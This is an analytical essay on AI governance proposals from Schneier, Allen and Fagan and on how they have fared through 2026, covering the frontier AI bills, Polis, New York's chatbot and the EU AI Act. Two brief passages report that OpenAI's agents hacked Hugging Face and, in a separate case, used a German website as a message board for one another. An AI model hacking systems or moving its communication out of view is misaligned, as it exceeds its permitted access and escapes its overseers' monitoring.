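Schneier's second recommendation is a new federal agency. He argues that trains, radio and nuclear power each led to one, and that AI will matter as much. Agencies also move faster than Congress. He wants this one to write rules and run the public option, which is a bad combination because it would be regulating its own competitors. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the commission was both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

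Ranalli doubts that politicians will act on harms that build up slowly, as with climate change. Schneier expects the harms to become more immediate once AI can use tools. At the time, ChatGPT could write a script for ordering a pizza but could not place the order. He says an AI will soon be able to buy books for its owner, and could ship 10,000 of them to a stranger by mistake.

That forecast was right, and what has happened since is more serious than his example. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and, in a separate case, turned a German website into a message board for one another. Schneier had expected his recommendations to come "no time soon", but Washington has since become more worried about AI. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces this concern to April 2026, when Anthropic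 announced a model with unprecedented hacking abilities.

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most capable AI models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who would test the models | Main rule |
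|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards |

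None of them is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Maloy. A fourth proposal, described in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026), is closer to the scale Schneier had in mind. It would create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban AI far beyond human ability.

The three bills meet only part of Schneier's request because they address catastrophic danger from frontier AI. He was at least as concerned about whose interests an AI serves, since a model that passes every safety test could still steer its user to a hotel that paid for the recommendation.

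Schneier's claim about speed is only partly right. Congress can draft bills quickly when it wants to. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the first FRONTIER Act was introduced in July 2026, seven weeks after the discussion draft behind it. Passing a law takes longer, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed. The executive branch has been faster, as Schneier would expect. A White House group, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. But an agency can act quickly only if it has enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposed approval system, which would have real force only if the government's testing center could keep up with every major release.

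### From a new agency to repairing democracy

*Rewiring Democracy* describes AI as an amplifier of power that helps both people who want more democracy and people who want less. Schneier and Sanders give governments four tasks: reform the AI industry, resist harmful uses, use AI responsibly, and renovate democracy. Sanders told WPSU that he watches the last most closely. He said better tools for hearing constituents matter little if politicians can draw district lines to choose their own voters.

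In the 2026 interview Schneier still wanted real regulation, but feared that "it's not going to matter". People can now download capable models, run them on a laptop and remove any safeguards a company added. He spoke of breaking up monopolies, taxing AI companies and changing how elections work, but the new agency did not come up.

Schneier may be giving up on regulation too early. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough for a regulator to watch, and the newest dangers appear in their models first. Regulating them could at least give society more time to prepare before models with the same abilities can run on a laptop. Cheap models also mean that universities can now afford to build a public option, as the Swiss did, but a citizen who can run a private assistant at home has less need for a government one.

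## Danielle Allen and Mark Fagan on using AI in government, 2025

Schneier wanted a public body to build its own AI, but Allen and Fagan are more interested in how governments should use the AI they can already get. Allen asks what the technology is for, while Fagan starts with failing public services.

### Freedom from and freedom to

Allen uses the distinction between negative and positive liberties that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous. Negative liberties are freedoms from interference, such as privacy and free expression. Positive liberties are freedoms to do things, by which Allen mainly means voting, running for office and sharing in a community's decisions. She thinks that people need both but that AI policy has mostly protected the negative ones, for example through rules on privacy and discrimination.

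Berlin distrusted positive liberty, fearing that rulers would claim to know what people really wanted and force it on them. Allen's version is safer because she ties it to democratic rights. Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap for Governing AI* that technology should help people flourish, meaning develop their potential, and that nobody can flourish without a say in the rules they live under.

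Ranalli lists fairness, transparency and explainability, security and safety, and accountability as AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and asks whether they go far enough. Allen considers them incomplete and adds three principles of her own. Human complementarity means that AI should add to human abilities rather than replace them. Pluralism means supporting the many kinds of human and machine intelligence instead of pursuing a single superior one. The third principle is that AI should support mental health and well-being as well as keep people safe.

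Allen's criticism fits Ranalli's list better than the OECD's text. Ranalli left out the OECD's first principle, which calls for AI that augments human abilities and increases well-being, and the principle he shortened to "fairness" also covers democratic values. Pluralism is what Allen adds to the OECD's principles.

Fagan accepts the principles and asks how to apply them. If an agency promises transparency, someone must be able to see how an algorithm reaches its decisions and know enough to spot a fault.

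### Start with the failing service

Fagan's test for a proposed use of AI starts with what he calls a pain point, a place where a public service works badly. Officials then ask whether AI is the best solution. They weigh the benefit against the direct costs, such as building the system and hiring experts, and against the risks of bias, lost privacy and poor security.

Fagan's best example is the judges who decide whether people qualify for Social Security disability payments. A judge has about four hours for a case and may have to search 500 to 1,000 pages for 20 facts. That leaves 14 to 29 seconds a page, even if the judge does nothing else. Fagan says AI could find the facts very quickly and give the judge a fuller picture of the person.

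He doesn't apply the rest of his test to this example, but it is easy to do. The benefit is large. The files are full of medical records, so the agency would have to control where they go and who can read them. The program might do worse on handwritten notes from a small clinic than on tidy records from a large hospital, which would hurt the small clinic's patients. The most dangerous error is a missing fact. A judge can check a diagnosis if the program gives the page number, but won't notice one that the program skipped. The agency should therefore test the program on old cases in which people have already found all 20 facts before using it.

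The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), an advocacy group, published a similar four-step test the same month. CDT also starts from the problems agencies and the public face, but it tells officials to explain their choice publicly, which Fagan's version leaves out. The OECD includes two risks he doesn't name in the episode: excluding people who can't use the technology, and doing nothing while a service keeps failing. Fagan takes up exclusion in a later article from Harvard Kennedy School, warning that a school enrollment chatbot is no use to parents who lack internet access or don't know how to question it.

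Fagan also suggests that AI could fill the gap as governments cut staff. The Roosevelt Institute describes a benefits system that went badly wrong after a similar change. Applicants had to use a website or a call center, where inexperienced workers faced complicated cases and millions of pages of documents. Denials rose by 50%, and many of the remaining state employees burned out correcting the mistakes. Modern AI is very different from online forms and a call center, and might have handled the documents better, but the case is a good reason to keep experienced staff until a new system has been shown to work.

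### AI in the loop

Many AI policies call for a "human in the loop", an expert who oversees what an algorithm does. For courts, Fagan prefers "AI in the loop", where a person makes the decision and AI helps. He would happily let AI estimate how long a case will take so that courts can schedule hearings better, but he wouldn't want an algorithm to decide his own case.

He knows a civil judge outside the United States who decides who was at fault in car accidents. The judge questions the drivers and forms a view of them, but isn't an expert in physics and can't tell from photographs how the cars collided. An AI that had examined thousands of crashes probably could. Allen says this is exactly what she means by human complementarity.

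The example also shows why the idea is hard to apply. The judge wants help on a point he can't check, so the AI may in effect decide the case, even though he formally makes the ruling. Allen and colleagues warn in their paper that judges may hand over more of their judgment in this way over time and weaken trust in the courts. One remedy is to treat the program like an expert witness, so that both drivers can see its analysis and challenge it.

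Fagan is also comfortable with face scans at Narita Airport near Tokyo. The airport scans a traveler's face at the first checkpoint and uses the scan to recognize the traveler at later ones. He sees little difference from showing a passport photo. The comparison works if travelers can refuse and the airport soon deletes the scans. Otherwise a face scan is more intrusive, because a camera can recognize people without their knowledge, and programs make more mistakes with some groups than others, as the research in Sweeney's episode showed. Narita at least agreed to outside scrutiny when it and the technology company NEC volunteered to try out the World Economic Forum's questionnaire for checking such systems, according to the Forum's *Responsible Limits on Facial Recognition* (2020).

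### How Polis finds agreement

Allen's main example of AI that helps people take part in politics is Polis, an online tool for large discussions. Ordinary surveys limit people to a few multiple-choice answers. With Polis, she says, people write in their own words, and language-processing software then sorts their comments to find hidden agreement.

Polis lets people write their own comments, but it finds agreement from votes. Participants mark other people's comments "agree", "disagree" or "pass". *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) explains that the votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. A statistical method then reduces the table to a few dimensions, which puts people who vote alike close together on a map. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes the next step, in which Polis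 divides these people into two to five groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly.

The software then looks for comments that every group is likely to approve. Suppose one group has 200 people and another has 100. Comment A has 90% approval in the large group and 10% in the small one, or 63% overall. Comment B has 60% approval in each. An ordinary poll would rank A first. A simple way to reward agreement between groups is to multiply the two approval rates, which scores A at 0.09 and B at 0.36.

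This worked well in Taiwan in 2015, when three ministries asked vTaiwan, a public consultation project, to take up the ride-hailing company Uber. People could call for banning Uber or for leaving it to the market. Within days the votes showed two camps, and the one opposed to Uber was about twice as large as the other, according to MIT Technology Review. To attract wider support, both sides began writing comments about issues such as passenger safety and insurance. Seven comments won almost universal approval. Audrey Tang, who later became digital minister, took the points of agreement into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and new regulations followed, according to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023).

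Allen says Taiwan has used Polis "very successfully". The usual evidence is that 80% of the issues on vTaiwan led to government action. Democracy Technologies traces this figure to vTaiwan's own website, where it was based on 26 issues from 2015 to 2018. The figure doesn't show how often the government would have acted anyway. The number of participants is also doubtful. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, a chapter from a book by Tang and the economist Glen Weyl, gives vTaiwan about 200,000 users at its peak, but Democracy Technologies gives 200,000 as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list. If both figures come from the list, far fewer people may have taken part.

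Officials could also refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and the process favored educated people who were comfortable with technology, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*. They use generative AI to summarize each group's position, so Allen's description fits the newer process better than the one that settled the Uber dispute.

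Polis can reveal agreement that heated argument would hide. It succeeded in Taiwan mostly on technology policy, with officials who wanted to use the results. Madrid's participation site, which worked differently, was less successful. The Living Library's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* reports that the Madrid site's users submitted 28,000 proposals and that one became policy.

### New York's chatbot and DOGE's contract reader

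Ranalli introduces the episode with a city chatbot that told restaurant owners they could serve food gnawed by rodents. New York City launched it in fall 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the chatbot approved serving cheese with rat bites, as long as the restaurant assessed the damage and told the customers. The chatbot also wrongly said an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

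Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot online and said that finding problems was how new technology improved. It improved somewhat, but not enough. Auditors tested it for the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) and got different answers to the same question. Even typing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the answer. Of 70 users who rated answers in July and August 2025, 50 were unhappy, but the 70 are a small and probably annoyed minority, since people asked more than 2,200 questions in that time. The accuracy figures are more useful. The city claimed over 95%, but the auditors recalculated its August figures and got 84.8% to 92.7%, so roughly one answer in 7 to one in 14 was wrong.

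Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). That August, the state comptroller found that the city had still only partly carried out advice from 2023 on governing its use of AI, City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports.

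The chatbot would have passed the first part of Fagan's test, because business owners do struggle with city rules. In the episode, he proposes a similar chatbot for taxpayers, one that answers at any hour and in many languages, as long as its answers are reliable. New York released its chatbot to the public before it met that condition. Los Angeles took a safer approach, using chatbots that drew on carefully chosen content and did not use large language models.

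In June 2025, three months after the interview, the news organization ProPublica reported on another cautionary example, an AI tool that an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had built to pick out Department of Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool read only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. The engineer told ProPublica that nobody should simply act on the tool's results, and Veterans Affairs said its staff reviewed the contracts.

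Fagan wants AI to do a similar job for disability judges, finding a few facts in a long document. The tool used cheap, outdated models. Better ones would make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't find facts in pages they weren't given. A trial on a few dozen contracts of known value would have exposed this problem.

In the episode, Allen gives DOGE some credit, agreeing that government needs modernizing, but she asks what checks apply to people who can use AI to access data across every agency. Her tone hardened in a later Ash Center article on what should come after DOGE, which contrasts her pluralism with "the current neoreactionary chaos".

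### Ordinary risks and unknown ones

Allen divides the risks of AI into two levels. Ordinary risks resemble those institutions already face, such as discrimination in hiring or in the courts. She thinks existing agencies can manage these if they hire people who understand the technology, audit each tool and run a pilot before the full launch. She prefers this "agile" approach, in which developers build and test in small steps, to building a whole system and releasing it at once.

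New York's experience shows that calling a project agile is not enough of a safeguard. When the auditors asked for detailed plans for MyCity, the $100 million web portal that included the chatbot, the city's technology office replied that it was using an agile method. After two years the chatbot was officially still in testing, although every business owner in the city could use it. A pilot needs a limited group of users and a standard that the system must meet before anyone expands it.

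The other level is dangers that nobody can yet describe. Allen expects them to arise because human intelligence will be "replicable at scale", so that pushing a button could create and coordinate things that people can't now imagine. To address these dangers, she wants the government to license frontier AI firms "in the same way that our national labs are licensed", with close reporting on what they discover.

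The comparison is slightly inaccurate because the federal government owns nearly all the national laboratories and hires contractors to run them. The licenses that private companies need to run nuclear reactors are a better model. Allen and colleagues describe the idea more precisely in their paper, in which a regulator would license laboratories whose new models are likely to have new abilities, set standards for testing and security, and decide what a model must pass before release.

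Jason Furman, an economist at the Kennedy School and a former adviser to President Obama, makes the best case against a plan like this in the Harvard Kennedy School article, although he doesn't mention Allen. He opposes an AI "super regulator" and wants the agencies that already oversee cars or medical devices to judge whether each product is safe. Allen agrees with him about ordinary risks, but they disagree about dangers that arise before a product exists. Recent events support Allen's view, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which no regulator of finished products would have been monitoring.

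Furman also fears that big AI companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals. Allen would presumably reply that only a few rich laboratories would need a license. That protects most start-ups, but not a company about to catch up with the leaders. Fagan unintentionally strengthens Furman's point when he says the government created the Interstate Commerce Commission to protect the railroads. Historians disagree about that, because farmers and merchants had also demanded the commission, but many accept that it later sheltered the railroads from competition.

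A license that only required companies to report discoveries and accidents would be a fairly light burden, while one that required them to wait for approval could delay them by months. In the episode, Allen asks only for licensing and reporting, but her paper also proposes control over releases. Starting with reports would give the government the information it needs to judge whether stricter control is worth the added burden.

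### The five recommendations since then

The episode page from Harvard Kennedy School lists five recommendations, three from Allen and two from Fagan:

1. License the firms that lead AI development and require them to report what they discover (Allen).
2. Support the "people's bid" for TikTok and other social media designed for the public good (Allen).
3. Set up state offices that use AI to make government more open and accountable (Allen).
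4. Create regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings for trying out new ideas (Fagan).
5. Adopt rules based on risk, as the European Union has done (Fagan).

The United States still has no license for frontier AI firms. In her paper, Allen had welcomed President Biden's 2023 order requiring companies to report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked it two months before the interview. Of the bills before Congress, Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to her idea because it would require approval before release.

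The TikTok bid failed. Congress had ordered TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or face a ban. Confino (2025) reported that the businessman Frank McCourt and his group Project Liberty made a formal offer with several investors in January 2025. They valued the business at $20 billion without its recommendation algorithm, which they planned to replace, and promised to collect less data, according to Briefly's *Billionaire investor Frank McCourt is not giving up on his dream*. ByteDance instead closed a deal on 22 January 2026 with a group led by the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX, according to Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026). Huamani (2026) reported that each of the three holds 15% and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Allen's broader wish for healthier social media doesn't depend on TikTok, but the bid was her only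 concrete way of achieving it at TikTok's scale.

Allen calls the state offices she proposes "GOAT" offices, for "greatest of all time", and intends them as an answer to DOGE. California has come closest with Engaged California, which the Ash Center describes as the country's first state-run program for public deliberation. The program gives residents a way to take part, which Allen considers the neglected half of AI policy, and a new law aims to make it permanent. Utah has had an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy since 2024, but it mainly deals with companies and regulation.

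Sandboxes have spread furthest. Utah's office can relax some rules for a company while the company tests a product, and a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 created a similar program. The EU's AI Act requires every member country to have at least one sandbox. Most of these are for companies, but Fagan wanted government bodies to experiment too. A sandbox would have suited New York's chatbot well.

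The AI Act is also the model for Fagan's last recommendation. The Act bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behavior. It allows high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets benefits, only under strict conditions. Providers of some other systems must tell people they are dealing with AI, and most uses face no new rules. In the later article, Fagan wrongly says the Act also bans cloning human beings, and he leaves out the high-risk level, which carries most of the Act's duties.

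Allen and colleagues found the draft Act too narrow because it regulated uses and had no plan for new dangers from more powerful models. The final version partly addresses this by placing separate duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect those models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported that month. The Act's bans have applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying most of them until as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. Fagan had asked in the episode how anyone would put good principles into practice, which Europe was still working out.
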